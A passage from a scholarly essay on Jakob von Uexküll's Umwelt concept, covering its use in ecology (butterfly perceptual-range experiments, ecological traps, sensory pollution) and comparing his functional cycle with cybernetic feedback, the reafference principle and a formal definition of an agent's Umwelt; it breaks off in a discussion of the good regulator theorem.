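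Uexküll limited an animal's Umwelt to what it perceives and acts on. This definition is of little use to ecologists, who also study how animals are affected by things they can't control, such as frost, floods and parasites. The German ecologist Karl Friederichs admired Uexküll as a pioneer but mostly used "Umwelt" to mean the external world. In the late 1930s the entomologist Hermann Weber proposed a compromise that kept the organism at the centre but included everything that acts on it, whether or not the organism perceives it. By Weber's definition, unlike Uexküll's, the static electric field that can lift a tick onto a cow is part of the tick's Umwelt.

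After the Second World War, the ecologists' meaning of "Umwelt" became dominant, largely through the work of August Thienemann, who studied lakes. "Umwelt" is now the ordinary German word for the environment, and *Umweltschutz* means environmental protection. Uexküll's institute in Hamburg closed in 1960. Rüting notes that by the 1970s people regretted the timing of the closure, because new institutions were taking up the "environmental problem".

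The ecologist Bodenheimer used Uexküll's original idea, that each animal has its own world, to argue against seeing a community of species as a harmonious whole. Uexküll himself, however, believed that organisms and their worlds fit together according to a plan of nature. Jax (2020), in *“Organismic” positions in early German-speaking ecology*, describes the dispute over whether such a community is itself a kind of organism. Thienemann had compared the cycling of nutrients in a lake to an animal's metabolism. Bodenheimer replied that an organism breaks down if one stage of its metabolism stops, whereas a lake without fish would still contain life, perhaps as a different community. He added that the same species may go on living together simply because conditions stay the same. In his view, each animal belongs to a community "by right of its own ecoworld", a term that Jax traces to Uexküll.

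### Habitat, niche and niche construction

Ecologists already had terms for how an organism relates to the place where it lives. A habitat, in the simplest sense, is the kind of place where a species occurs, such as a peat bog. "Niche" has had at least three meanings, from Joseph Grinnell (1917), Charles Elton (1927) and G. Evelyn Hutchinson (1957).

Hutchinson's version is the most exact. It gives every condition or resource that affects a species its own axis, for example temperature, moisture and the amount of food. Each point in the resulting space is one combination of values, and the niche is the set of points at which the species can persist:

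niche = all combinations (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) at which the population can at least replace itself

Competitors may keep a species out of part of this space, so ecologists distinguish the fundamental niche, which the species could occupy without competitors, from the smaller realised niche, which it occupies.

Niche construction is the process by which organisms change the conditions under which they and others live and evolve. Each of these concepts can come apart from Umwelt:

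| Concept | What it covers | A case where it differs from Umwelt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habitat | The kind of place where a species lives | A meadow suits a butterfly that is too far away to detect it |
| Grinnell's niche | The climate, cover and food that a species needs | Average rainfall decides whether a bird's food plants grow, but the bird perceives only the day's weather |
| Elton's niche | A species' place in the community, especially what it eats and what eats it | A bat and a nightjar both hunt flying insects at night, the bat by echoes and the nightjar by sight |
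| Hutchinson's niche | All combinations of conditions in which a species can persist | A poison that an animal can't detect lowers its chance of survival |
| Niche construction | The changes that organisms make to living conditions | A tree shades the ground and alters the soil, though Uexküll gave plants no Umwelt |

Niche construction also accounts for history, which the Umwelt concept does not. A list of what a honeybee can sense and do explains why it lands on a flower today, but Corris argues that it leaves out how bee and flower came to fit each other. She proposes describing an organism's environment as a developmental niche that organisms shape and are shaped by, both as individuals grow and as populations evolve.

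### Functional habitat

Conservationists often map habitat by types of land cover, such as woodland or grassland. Van Dyck (2012), in *Changing organisms in rapidly changing anthropogenic landscapes*, objects that these types reflect human perception and may mean little to another species. Drawing on the Umwelt, he recommends mapping functional habitat, meaning the things an animal consumes and the conditions it needs, provided it can move between them. A butterfly needs one plant for its caterpillars and perhaps another for nectar. If the two plants are too far apart for it to reach both, neither site is habitat on its own, even if the map shows both as good grassland.

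Manning, Lindenmayer and Nix (2004), in *Continua and Umwelt*, had earlier used the concept against a model that treats patches of habitat as islands surrounded by hostile land. The surrounding land is not hostile to every animal. In southeastern Australia, several bird species that ecologists had thought sensitive to changes in vegetation used plantations of imported pine. In another study they cite, black woodpeckers had more territories per square kilometre in forested regions than in farmland, but the difference disappeared when researchers counted only the area of forest in each.

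These are good reasons to distrust land-use categories, but they are weak evidence of what birds perceive. Manning and colleagues write that the Australian species "responded to (therefore perceived)" the same landscape differently, but a difference in response doesn't imply a difference in perception. A bird may be missing from a plantation because it finds too little food there or because predators kill it, even if it perceives the pines exactly as its neighbours do. Bird counts show which places birds use, but experiments are needed to establish what they can detect.

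*Quantitative analysis of changes in movement behaviour within and outside habitat* (Schtickzelle, Joiris and colleagues, 2007) describes such an experiment with the bog fritillary. This butterfly lives in wet meadows and bogs where bistort grows, the only plant its caterpillars and adults feed on. The researchers released butterflies on unsuitable land 15, 30 or 60 metres from habitat and recorded the direction of their first five metres of flight. They made 30 releases of each sex at each distance, but released no females at 60 metres because the species is protected and they didn't want to lose them.

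Butterflies of both sexes headed for the habitat from 15 metres away far more often than chance would predict, but flew in all directions from 30 and 60 metres. A suitable meadow 60 metres away therefore seems to be outside the butterfly's Umwelt, although the species can travel several kilometres between sites.

Schtickzelle and colleagues conclude that the butterflies perceive both of the reserves they studied as fragmented. In the first reserve, the nearest patch is on average 54 metres away, well beyond the range at which the butterflies responded. In the second, the average is 23 metres, with a range of 13 to 37. The experiment places the limit of detection between 15 and 30 metres, so a butterfly in the second reserve may often be able to detect the next patch. Releases at 20 and 25 metres would help settle this.

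The short range affects how the animals should travel. Computer simulations had predicted that an animal that can't detect its destination does best to fly fairly straight, since turning often would keep it searching the same ground. Bog fritillaries did fly straighter outside their habitat than inside it, and each stretch between turns was about twice as long. But this prediction relies only on the idea of a perceptual range, the distance at which an animal can detect something, so the word "Umwelt" adds nothing to it.

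Uexküll's theory may be more useful on a question the experiment left open. Schtickzelle and colleagues could not tell whether butterflies released at 30 metres were unable to find the habitat or were not motivated to go there. If a meadow's tone depends on what the butterfly needs, a female ready to lay eggs might turn towards bistort from farther away than one that has just laid them. Researchers could test this by releasing both from the same distances. If both respond at the same range, the sense organs probably set the limit, but if they don't, a single figure for the species' perceptual range would be misleading.

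### One species in two landscapes

Perceptual range may also differ between populations. The speckled wood butterfly lives in both continuous forest and farmland with scattered woods and hedges. Öckinger and Van Dyck (2012), in *Landscape Structure Shapes Habitat Finding Ability in a Butterfly*, collected butterflies from two landscapes of each kind and raised their offspring under the same laboratory conditions. They then released 201 of the offspring in open fields, 50 or 100 metres from a tall hedgerow.

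Of the 159 butterflies that took off, 112 reached the hedge. Some flew straight to it, while others first made loops or zigzags. Among those that looped or zigzagged, butterflies of farmland origin started flying straight toward it from farther away. None of the butterflies had flown in a landscape before, so experience can't explain the difference. The cause may be genetic, or the mothers may have influenced their offspring in some other way.

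The practical advantage in this experiment was small, and butterflies of farmland origin were not significantly more likely to reach the hedge than those of forest origin. Still, if the difference in range is real, the same gap between two woods could be a greater barrier to one population than to another, and a conservationist who moved butterflies from forest to farmland might be putting them in a landscape they are less able to search.

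### Does functional habitat predict numbers?

Conservationists mainly want to know whether a map of functional habitat predicts how many animals a site will support. *Suitability and Transferability of the Resource-Based Habitat Concept* (Turlure, Schtickzelle and colleagues, 2019) tested this on the cranberry fritillary, another bog butterfly. Its caterpillars eat small cranberry and shelter in hummocks of bog moss, whose interior stays at about 14 °C. The adults feed on nectar from other plants.

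The researchers used 15 populations to build three kinds of model, based on vegetation type, the mix of plant species, or the resources the butterfly uses. Each predicted a minimum and a maximum population size. They tested these predictions against counts from 13 other populations over two years, which gave 26 cases. The observed number fell within the resource model's range in 62% of cases, compared with 46% for vegetation type and 19% for the mix of plants.

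The overlap between caterpillar and adult resources had about three times as much effect on both the lowest and the highest numbers at a site as the abundance of cranberry, the caterpillars' food plant. Planting more cranberry far from any nectar may therefore do little to increase those numbers.

The percentages alone don't show how precise the predictions are, because a model that predicts a wide range is more likely to include the right answer. Also, in a separate study of five butterfly species within one reserve, the mix of plants explained where the adults of three species were, including the cranberry fritillary, better than resources did.

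The Umwelt concept's role in this success is also doubtful. Turlure and colleagues link their approach to the concept, but their resource model uses counts of plants and moss hummocks and includes no measurement of what a butterfly perceives. An ecologist who had never heard of Uexküll could have built it from a list of what the species needs at each stage of life. The concept contributed by encouraging people to look for things that a vegetation map leaves out, such as a cool hummock for a caterpillar.

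### Ecological and sensory traps

An animal can also perceive a place clearly but misjudge what it is. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light its surface reflects, which vibrates mostly in the horizontal plane. Dry asphalt can reflect light in the same way, so mayflies lay their eggs on it, and the eggs dry out. The mayflies respond to the light's polarisation rather than its brightness. In field experiments, they gather over shiny black plastic but largely ignore aluminium foil, which is brighter but polarises light only weakly.

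Ecologists call a place an ecological trap if animals prefer it, or choose it as readily as a better site, although they survive or reproduce less well there. The cue they rely on was once reliable, but people have changed the landscape faster than the animals have adapted. To demonstrate a trap, researchers have to measure both the preference and its effect on survival or reproduction. Many dead insect eggs on a road are not enough evidence if the insects laid them there only because they had no water nearby.

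"Sensory trap" is a related term for a stimulus that exploits a response evolved for something else. Some orchids, for example, attract male wasps by resembling female wasps. People can produce the same effect by accident. In Australia, male jewel beetles try to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are brown, shiny and dimpled like a female's wing cases but much larger.

The functional cycle helps explain why the mayfly's mistake goes uncorrected, which her perception alone does not. She perceives polarised light normally, but laying eggs on the road completes her cycle as well as laying them in a stream, and she gets no later cue that the eggs have died. Uexküll's tick, by contrast, notices when it has landed on something cold and can try again. The comparison suggests that traps will persist most where the harm arises outside the animal's Umwelt, and that animals will escape more easily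 when they can taste or feel the bad outcome.

Researchers could test this prediction by comparing traps that harm an animal at once with traps that harm only its offspring. Even if it holds, natural selection may still end a trap that no individual can detect, because mayflies that avoid asphalt will leave more offspring.

### Pollution by light, noise and chemicals

Sensory pollution is human-made stimulation that interferes with the information animals use. It can create a false cue or hide a true one. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is normally over the sea, so lamps behind the beach can draw them inland. Traffic noise can mask the lower notes of a bird's song from rivals and mates. Ozone breaks down some of the chemicals in flower scents, so a moth may lose the trail to a flower.

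Öckinger and Van Dyck tested an extreme version of this last case by removing both antennae, the main organs of smell, from 40 female speckled woods. Only 41% of those that flew reached the hedge, compared with 81% of intact females. Ten females that lost a single antenna still set off in the right direction, which suggests that injury alone did not cause the difference. But antennae also detect touch and air movement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of smell.

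Females from farmland still tended to set off towards the hedge without their antennae, while those from forest did not. In a direct comparison, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. If it is real, farmland butterflies may use sight better when smell fails, and the same air pollution would harm the two populations unequally.

The concept of Umwelt is most useful here in showing that common measurements of light and noise describe pollution of the human Umwelt. The lux, the usual unit for the brightness of street lighting, weights each wavelength by the human eye's sensitivity to it, and noise surveys commonly use a decibel scale adjusted to human hearing. Two lamps with the same value in lux can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they attract an insect that sees ultraviolet light, and a site that is quiet to humans may be loud to an animal that hears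 other frequencies.

The same reasoning leads to measures designed around an animal's senses. Shields keep lamplight off nesting beaches, and amber lamps disturb hatchling turtles less than white ones because hatchlings respond more weakly to long wavelengths. Dark solar panels attract water insects, as asphalt does, because the insects mistake them for water. White grid lines, which look like a minor design change to a person, break up this apparent water surface, and field tests have found that they make the panels much less attractive to the insects.

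### Umwelt transitions

Uexküll wrote as if the relations between animals and their surroundings were largely stable. To account for change, the philosopher Morten Tønnessen introduced the term "Umwelt transition" for a lasting, systematic change from one typical form of an Umwelt to another. The transition can concern an individual, a population, a species or a human culture. Some transitions are regular, such as a caterpillar's change into a butterfly. Others happen once, and Tønnessen describes present-day climate change as a global transition that affects Umwelten in different ways.

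*Umwelt Collapse* (2023) applies the theory to endangered species, describing how the connections between different aspects of an Umwelt become unreliable during an ecological crisis and may break down. The mayfly on the asphalt fits this description because she still perceives and acts as before, but her actions no longer produce young.

Tønnessen's definition is so broad that it covers both metamorphosis and mass extinction, and it sets no minimum size for a change to count. Release experiments like those with the speckled wood could make the definition more exact, because they measure a detection distance that researchers can compare between generations.

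Conservationists also need to distinguish changes in an animal's Umwelt from changes in its surroundings, because either can happen without the other. Suppose a farmer drains a wet meadow 200 metres from the meadow where a bog fritillary has spent its whole life. The butterfly's Umwelt doesn't change, but its offspring have one fewer place to settle. If the farmer instead puts a bright lamp beside a meadow full of moths, the light may greatly change the moths' Umwelt at night without changing the plants. An ordinary vegetation survey would show the loss of the first meadow but no change in the second.

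## The functional cycle compared with cybernetic feedback

Ecologists mostly borrowed Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, while writers on cybernetics have taken more interest in his functional cycle. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) defined cybernetics in the subtitle of his book *Cybernetics* as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the field's founding essay to Wiener's war work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

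### Negative feedback in numbers

In negative feedback, a measured deviation from a target produces an action that reduces the deviation. Suppose a room should be at 20 °C but is at 12 °C, and a controller corrects half of the remaining deviation every ten minutes. The deviation falls from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1, as the room warms to 16, 18 and 19 °C. In general:

next deviation = (1 − k) × present deviation

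Here k is the share of the deviation that the controller corrects at each step, in this case 0.5. The controller needs no plan for the whole sequence because it measures again before every step. If someone opens a window, the controller starts from the new deviation.

Stronger correction can make the room's temperature less stable. If the controller can both heat and cool, and k is 1.5, the deviation goes from 8 to −4, 2 and −1, so the room swings between too cold and too hot but eventually settles. If k is 2.5, the deviation goes from 8 to −12, 18 and −27, and the swings keep growing.

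In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which came out of the war work, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described such swings in a machine that chases a moving light. The machine overshoots, turns back too hard and eventually misses. They saw a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when one lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

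### What the functional cycle has and lacks

| Part of the controller | Heated room | Functional cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Receptor |
| Effector | Heater | Muscles and other organs of action |
| Return path | Warmer air reaches the thermometer | The action changes what the receptor picks up from the object |
| Target value | 20 °C | None stated |
| Error signal | 20 °C minus the reading | None stated |

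Uexküll's functional cycle is a loop, but it includes no comparison between what the animal perceives and what it should perceive. For some cycles, we can supply the comparison by setting the target at zero. In what *Theoretical Biology* calls the enemy-circle, an animal smells an enemy and flees, and the smell fades. If the target is no smell, the smell is the error, and fleeing reduces it. This fits Uexküll's rule that the effect mark extinguishes the perception mark.

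Uexküll also wrote that even a slight sign of an enemy makes the animal start the whole act of flight or defence. A faint smell therefore has the same effect as a strong one, whereas the controller in the example makes small corrections for small errors. This doesn't rule out negative feedback, because a simple thermostat uses negative feedback and can only switch its heater on or off.

Functional cycles that end in a meal are harder to describe as negative feedback. An animal that follows a scent to its source usually smells more of it as it gets closer, so the strength of the smell can't be the error that the animal's movement reduces. The error could be the animal's distance from the food or the angle between its path and the source, but neither appears in Uexküll's diagram.

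In some functional cycles, the animal doesn't correct its movement while it acts. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that a frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to guide the movement, and they classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Similarly, a tick that lets go of its twig can't steer its fall. Uexküll still counted the drop as a cycle, because landing gives the tick its next cue. His closed loop therefore covers any action whose result the animal perceives, even one it can no longer correct.

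The cycle also contains no quantities. The controllers with k at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 have the same parts in the same order, so a diagram of the loop can't show which will reach the target.

### The loop inside the animal

*Theoretical Biology* contains two versions of the loop. The simpler one is the functional cycle, in which the central nervous system has a "mark-organ" for perceiving and an "action-organ" for acting. In this version, an animal can find out what it has done only through the object.

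For the highest animals, Uexküll added a "new circle" that connects the action-organ back to the mark-organ inside the central nervous system. He wrote that an animal can control its own actions once the movements of its limbs enter the mark-organ.

He used the new circle mainly to explain how animals come to perceive tools. An animal without it perceives only objects, but one that has it can attach what it perceives to its own rule for acting. It may then perceive a thing by its function, as people see a ladder as something to climb.

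It is unclear what signal this inner loop carries. In the diagram the loop starts at the action-organ, which suggests that the animal registers its own commands. But Uexküll's sentence about limbs could also describe signals from sense organs in the muscles after the limb has moved. The two readings differ for an animal with a paralysed leg, which could still register a command to the leg but would receive no signal of movement.

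### The fly in the striped cylinder

Thirty years after Uexküll drew his inner loop, the German physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed the reafference principle. Hoffmann (2018), in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, explains that they reversed the usual question about reflexes by starting with a command to the muscles and asking what the nervous system does with the sensory input that the movement causes. They called this input reafference, and input with any other cause exafference.

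*On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1979) describes an experiment in which a hoverfly of the genus *Eristalis* walked inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned with it. When the cylinder stood still, the fly could turn freely, although its own turning also moved the stripes across its eyes. If the fly always followed moving stripes, every turn it began should have produced a counter-turn.

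Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of the command, the efference copy, and uses it to cancel the expected input. Suppose the fly turns 10° to the right. The stripes sweep 10° to the left across its eyes, the copy cancels that motion, and nothing remains for the fly to follow. If the cylinder also rotates 3° to the left, the stripes sweep 13°, and the fly responds to the remaining 3°.

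To test whether the fly was blind while turning, the experimenters twisted its head by 180°, which reverses the direction in which the stripes seem to move. A blind fly would have turned as before, but this one spun round and round. In the numbers above, its eyes now signal 10° to the right while the copy still predicts 10° to the left. The difference is 20° to the right, so the fly turns further right, which moves the stripes again.

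The experiment doesn't prove that there is an efference copy. As Heisenberg and Wolf note, Mittelstaedt himself pointed out in 1951 that the fly's behaviour can be explained without one. The fly's urge to turn and its tendency to follow the stripes could simply add together, with the urge strong enough to win, as a driver can turn a steering wheel that pulls back towards the centre. With the head reversed, both would push the same way, and the fly would spin.

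Heisenberg and Wolf found better evidence in fruit flies. They glued each fly to an instrument that measured how hard it tried to turn, and a motor could move the scene around the fly in response. The flies made short bursts of turning effort. During a burst, a fly ignored scene movement in the direction its own turn would cause, but responded quickly and vigorously to movement the opposite way. Blindness or an overpowering urge to turn would not easily explain why the fly responded to only one direction. But the result does not show that the fly subtracts an exact number of degrees.

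As further evidence, Hoffmann describes an experiment in which Kornmüller paralysed volunteers' eye muscles with curare and told them to look right. They saw the whole scene jump to the right because their eyes hadn't moved, so the image didn't shift on the retina to cancel the expected shift. But a command to several pairs of eye muscles and a shift of the retinal image are different kinds of signal, so one can't be subtracted directly from the other. Hoffmann concludes that the "copy" must contain a prediction of the sensory result.

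Uexküll's new circle and the reafference principle both include a path from action back to perception inside the nervous system. Koenderink (2015), in *Esse est percipi & verum factum est*, says that the circle is what later became widely known as the reafference principle, and that it predicts the effects of commands on the senses. This reads the later theory back into the diagram, because Uexküll mentions no prediction or cancelling when he introduces the circle in *Theoretical Biology*. He also reserved the circle for the highest animals, whereas von Holst and Mittelstaedt worked with a fly.

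Even the reafference principle is not strictly negative feedback. In von Holst's model, the command drives the muscles and a copy of it cancels the incoming signal. Powers (2010), in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, shows that small changes would turn this into a negative feedback system. The command would go only to a comparator, which would treat it as the target and subtract the incoming signal from it. The muscles would then work to remove the difference. Hoffmann describes such a loop in muscle control, where one nerve signal sets a desired length and sensors in the muscle help contract it until it reaches that length.

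### Anticipation and influence

Biologists and engineers had described feedback in living bodies before Uexküll did. Bissell (2017), in *The Information Turn in Modelling People and Society*, starts with the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger. In 1877, Pflüger reasoned that since sharp vision requires the right amount of excitation in the optic nerve, this excitation must itself control how wide the pupil opens.

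Felix Lincke, a professor of mechanical engineering in Darmstadt, came closer to the modern idea in a lecture published in 1879. He divided regulating machines into an indicator, a modifier, a transmission system and a motor, and found the same functions in the human body. He also identified the error signal, writing that we direct our actions by "the difference between the will and the perceived or imagined reality". This comparison is missing from Uexküll's diagrams of some forty years later.

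The physiologist Richard Wagner studied control processes in organisms from the mid-1920s. In 1932 he anonymously published a short book that applied feedback to unemployment and deflation. He later claimed to have been first with some cybernetic ideas. Bissell considers these claims excessive, and they left Wagner somewhat isolated among German cyberneticists.

Bissell thinks that Uexküll's picture of an organism and its surroundings is perhaps the clearest view of biological feedback before the Second World War. That seems right for the feedback path through the outside world, which Uexküll drew more explicitly than anyone else in this group. Lincke's account is clearer about how a controller uses the feedback it receives.

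Several writers have connected Uexküll with the beginnings of cybernetics. Kari Lagerspetz (2001) makes this connection in the title of an article, *Jakob von Uexküll and the origins of cybernetics*. Cannizzaro argues in *On form, function and meaning* that Uexküll and the Scottish zoologist D'Arcy Thompson anticipated basic principles of the field. Thure von Uexküll wrote that people now describe his father's functional cycle as a "cybernetic model".

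The claim is partly right if anticipation means having a similar idea earlier. Uexküll drew a closed loop between animal and object more than twenty years before the 1943 essay, though without a target or an error signal. Whether he helped bring about cybernetics is a separate question. Bissell finds that later pioneers, in Germany and elsewhere, knew little of this early work, but that it gradually informed the ideas of German cyberneticists. Warren McCulloch, one of the field's founders, recalled that its meetings began chiefly because Wiener and his friends had shown how widely feedback applied, "from steam engines to human societies".

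The surviving publications don't always show whether Uexküll influenced early cybernetics. The 1943 essay cites nobody, so the absence of his name is weak evidence against influence. *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (von Holst and Mittelstaedt, 1950) is stronger evidence, because it cites dozens of works and none by Uexküll. However, it incorporates comments by Konrad Lorenz, who knew Uexküll's theory well, so an indirect influence is possible. Rüting also reports that Uexküll influenced Ludwig von Bertalanffy's system theory, a neighbouring field. But only a letter or an early citation would show that he influenced the founders of cybernetics, and without one, independent discovery is the better explanation.

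### Purpose in animals and machines

Uexküll and the founders of cybernetics drew opposite conclusions from their loops. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. They argued that a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own but a clock doesn't, because a clock runs in an orderly way without heading for any final state. They defined teleological, or goal-directed, behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The torpedo responds to its present error, so no future event has to cause what it does now.

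On this definition, animals and machines can have purposes in the same sense. Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged deep differences in materials and internal structure, but they saw no quality unique to organisms that would require a separate method of study. Uexküll insisted that there was such a quality. In a 1940 passage that Cannizzaro quotes, he wrote that behaviours "are not mechanically regulated, but meaningfully organized".

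His diagrams don't support this conclusion. A target-seeking torpedo has a sensor, an effector and a return path through the outside world. An engineer can also add an inner loop by sending a machine's commands back to the part that processes its sensor readings. Uexküll even used the simpler diagram for reflexes, which he thought unfold more or less automatically, so the fact that the diagram fits a behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour isn't automatic.

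*Theoretical Biology* contains a separate argument. Uexküll held that a reflex uses a ready-made structure, while in instinctive action the animal can build up the rule for acting and break it down again. He thought some cases of this required "super-mechanical" regulation by protoplasm, the living substance of cells. But this shows at most that the machines he knew couldn't reorganise themselves. Rosenblueth and colleagues agreed that a robot built in 1943 would have only rudimentary learning and memory, but expected engineers to do better with other materials.

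Uexküll could have made a stronger objection by asking where the target comes from. People chose 20 °C for the room and a target for the torpedo. Negative feedback explains how a system reaches its target, but not why it has that target. A biologist can answer that natural selection favoured animals whose targets kept them alive, which requires no operator inside the animal. Uexküll rejected Darwin's theory and relied on a plan of nature instead. The dispute is therefore about where the target value comes from, which his diagrams leave out.

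## What an agent can distinguish and whether it needs a model

Uexküll never gave an exact rule for deciding what belongs to an Umwelt. The mathematicians Ay and Löhr propose one in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2015). They describe the functional cycle as a loop between an agent and a world. The world's current state determines the probability of each sensor reading. The agent then acts, and its action and the current state together determine the probability of each next state.

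Ay and Löhr count two states of the world as a single state of an agent's Umwelt if the agent can never tell them apart through its sensors and actions. This groups the states of the world into classes. A set of states is a "distinction" if knowing the current class is always enough to tell whether the current state is in the set. If the classes are A, B and C, the set of all states in A or B is a distinction, but a set containing only half of A is not.

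The collection of all these distinctions is a sigma-algebra. It contains the empty set, the complement of every set in it, and the union of any sequence of its sets. With n classes there are 2ⁿ distinctions, counting the empty set and the whole world. In the finite case, the classes and the distinctions determine each other, so we can work with the classes alone. Ay and Löhr use sigma-algebras because this correspondence can fail when there are infinitely many classes.

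### A corridor with a lamp

In a hypothetical world, a corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and a lamp that is either on or off. The world has 4 × 2 = 8 states. An agent in the corridor has one sensor, which fires only in cell 4, and it can either wait or step right. If it steps right in cell 4, it stays there. The lamp affects neither the sensor nor the agent's movement.

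The sensor's immediate response puts the two states with the agent in cell 4 in one class and the other six in another. Ay and Löhr identify such distinctions with the simple form of Uexküll's perception world.

Action adds further distinctions. By Ay and Löhr's definition, two states w and w′ are in the same class if, for every sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃, …,

P(sensor readings | start in w, perform a₁, a₂, a₃, …) = P(sensor readings | start in w′, perform a₁, a₂, a₃, …)

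An agent that keeps stepping right gets these readings, where 1 means that the sensor fires:

| Starting cell | Successive readings |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, … |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … |

The four cells produce four different sequences, so the agent's Umwelt has four classes and 2⁴ = 16 distinctions. An observer who can see everything in the corridor can make 2⁸ = 256 distinctions. Each class contains one state with the lamp on and one with it off. The agent cannot tell these two states apart by any sequence of actions, so the lamp is not part of its Umwelt.

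If the agent could only wait, cells 1 to 3 would all give zeros forever, and there would be two classes. If it could only step right, there would still be four classes, as there would be if something else moved it right. Ay and Löhr would call such an agent a passive observer because it has no choice of action.

Ay and Löhr also considered a definition based on the laws by which the world changes. It starts with the sensor's two classes and splits a class whenever an action leads its members to different classes. In the corridor, cell 3 separates from cells 1 and 2 because a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4. Cell 2 then separates from cell 1 because a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. This gives the same four classes.

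The two definitions can give different results when chance is involved. In an example from the paper, the sensor reads 0 or 1 at random in state 1. The world then moves with equal probability to state 2, where the reading is always 0, or state 3, where it is always 1. After that it stays in state 4, where the readings are random again. Whether the world starts in state 1 or state 4, the agent's readings look like fair coin tosses. Someone who knows the laws can separate the two states, because state 1 leads to states that the agent can distinguish and state 4 doesn't. The agent has no access to the laws, so Ay and Löhr take the coarser classes, based on readings alone, as its Umwelt.

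### The difficulty with the effect world

Uexküll's Umwelt also includes an effect world, but Ay and Löhr found no natural way to define one as a set of distinctions. A sensor reading depends on the state of the world, so any set of readings picks out the states that can produce those readings. States can't be grouped in the same way by the action that led to them, because different actions can lead to the same state. For example, an agent in cell 4 may have stepped there from cell 3 or waited where it was.

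Even if someone defined the effect world, it would still have to be combined with the perception world. One could keep only the distinctions that belong to both worlds, or combine all the distinctions from either. Ay and Löhr tested these options on a passive observer, which can't act, and a blind actor, which acts but has no sensors:

| Agent | Only shared distinctions | All distinctions combined | Ay and Löhr's definition |
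| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive observer | No Umwelt | The perception world | At least the perception world |
| Blind actor | No Umwelt | The effect world | No Umwelt |

They think an agent watching a varied world should have an Umwelt even if it can't act, so they reject keeping only the distinctions shared by perception and action. They also reject combining all the distinctions, because only an outside observer can distinguish the blind actor's effects. Their definition therefore starts with perception and uses action to extend it.

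This departs from Uexküll's statement that everything a subject does belongs to its effect world. Suppose the agent in the corridor could also switch the lamp on and off. Doing so wouldn't change its readings, so by Ay and Löhr's definition the lamp would still be outside its Umwelt. Uexküll's functional cycle supports their definition here, since an action whose result the animal never perceives doesn't close the loop.

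### What the classes leave out

The classes describe what an agent could find out in principle. Ay and Löhr fix the sequence of actions in advance and ignore the agent's memory, so an agent that forgets every reading has the same four classes as one that records them all. But the sensor is silent in cells 1, 2 and 3, so only the later readings show where the agent started, and an agent with no memory can't combine them.

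The definition also compares what would happen under every possible sequence of actions from the same starting state, but a real animal can try only one. Once it has jumped off a ledge, it can't go back to find out what it would have perceived by staying.

Uexküll's notion of tone is missing too. Hunger changes what a hermit crab does with an anemone, but the crab's classes stay the same if its senses and possible actions do.

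The definition is an exact version of the selective reading, since it starts with a complete world and picks out the differences the agent can detect. The lamp is in the example only because whoever drew the corridor included it. Ay and Löhr treat this outer world as objective, whereas Uexküll regarded an animal's surroundings as the observer's own Umwelt.

### The counterworld

In 1909 Uexküll described something inside the animal that stands for outside objects. He called it the counterworld (Gegenwelt), and sometimes the "mirror world". Brentari identifies it with the spatial patterns of active nerve fibres that Uexküll thought served higher animals as signs of outside objects. Uexküll called such a pattern a schema, a term he took from Kant, for whom schemata connect concepts to what the senses supply.

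Uexküll claimed that an animal distinguishes exactly as many types of object as it has schemata (translated in Chien 2004, *Schema as both the key to and the puzzle of life*). This can't be a rule about distinctions in Ay and Löhr's sense, because the memoryless agent in the corridor has four classes and no schemata.

Uexküll was inconsistent about whether schemata look like their objects. In a passage that Chien translates, he wrote that "in their form they resemble those objects", but in the same book he used a triangle of active fibres to represent a circle.

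By 1920 Uexküll had settled on the more modest claim that a schema was a "summary combination" of an object's most important parts, as exact as each animal needed. The philosopher Ernst Cassirer objected in his notes that Uexküll had conceived the schema too narrowly, as an image in space. The smell of butyric acid, for instance, has no outline that nerve fibres could copy.

A small change to the corridor shows when an agent needs something like a counterworld. Suppose the agent always starts in cell 1, keeps stepping right, and must sound a buzzer only in cell 3. The sensor is silent in cells 1, 2 and 3, so an agent that responds only to its present reading can't reliably treat them differently. An agent that counts its steps can sound the buzzer when the count reaches two. The counter looks nothing like a corridor, but it is an internal model because its states correspond to cells and guide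 the agent's actions. If the task were only to reach cell 4, the agent could do it without a model by always stepping right.

### The good regulator theorem

The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, made a much more general claim. Their theorem concerns a regulator whose responses, together with events in the rest of the system, produce outcomes. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when the outcome varies less:

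H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Suppose the weather is cold, cool or warm with equal probability, and a heater can be on high, on low or off. If the heater is on high in cold weather, on low in cool weather and off in warm weather, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy of its temperature is 0. If the heater stays on low, the room has three equally likely temperatures and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

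Conant and Ashby assumed that each event in the system has a fixed probability and described a regulator by how likely it is to make each response to each event. For simplicity, they also assumed that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

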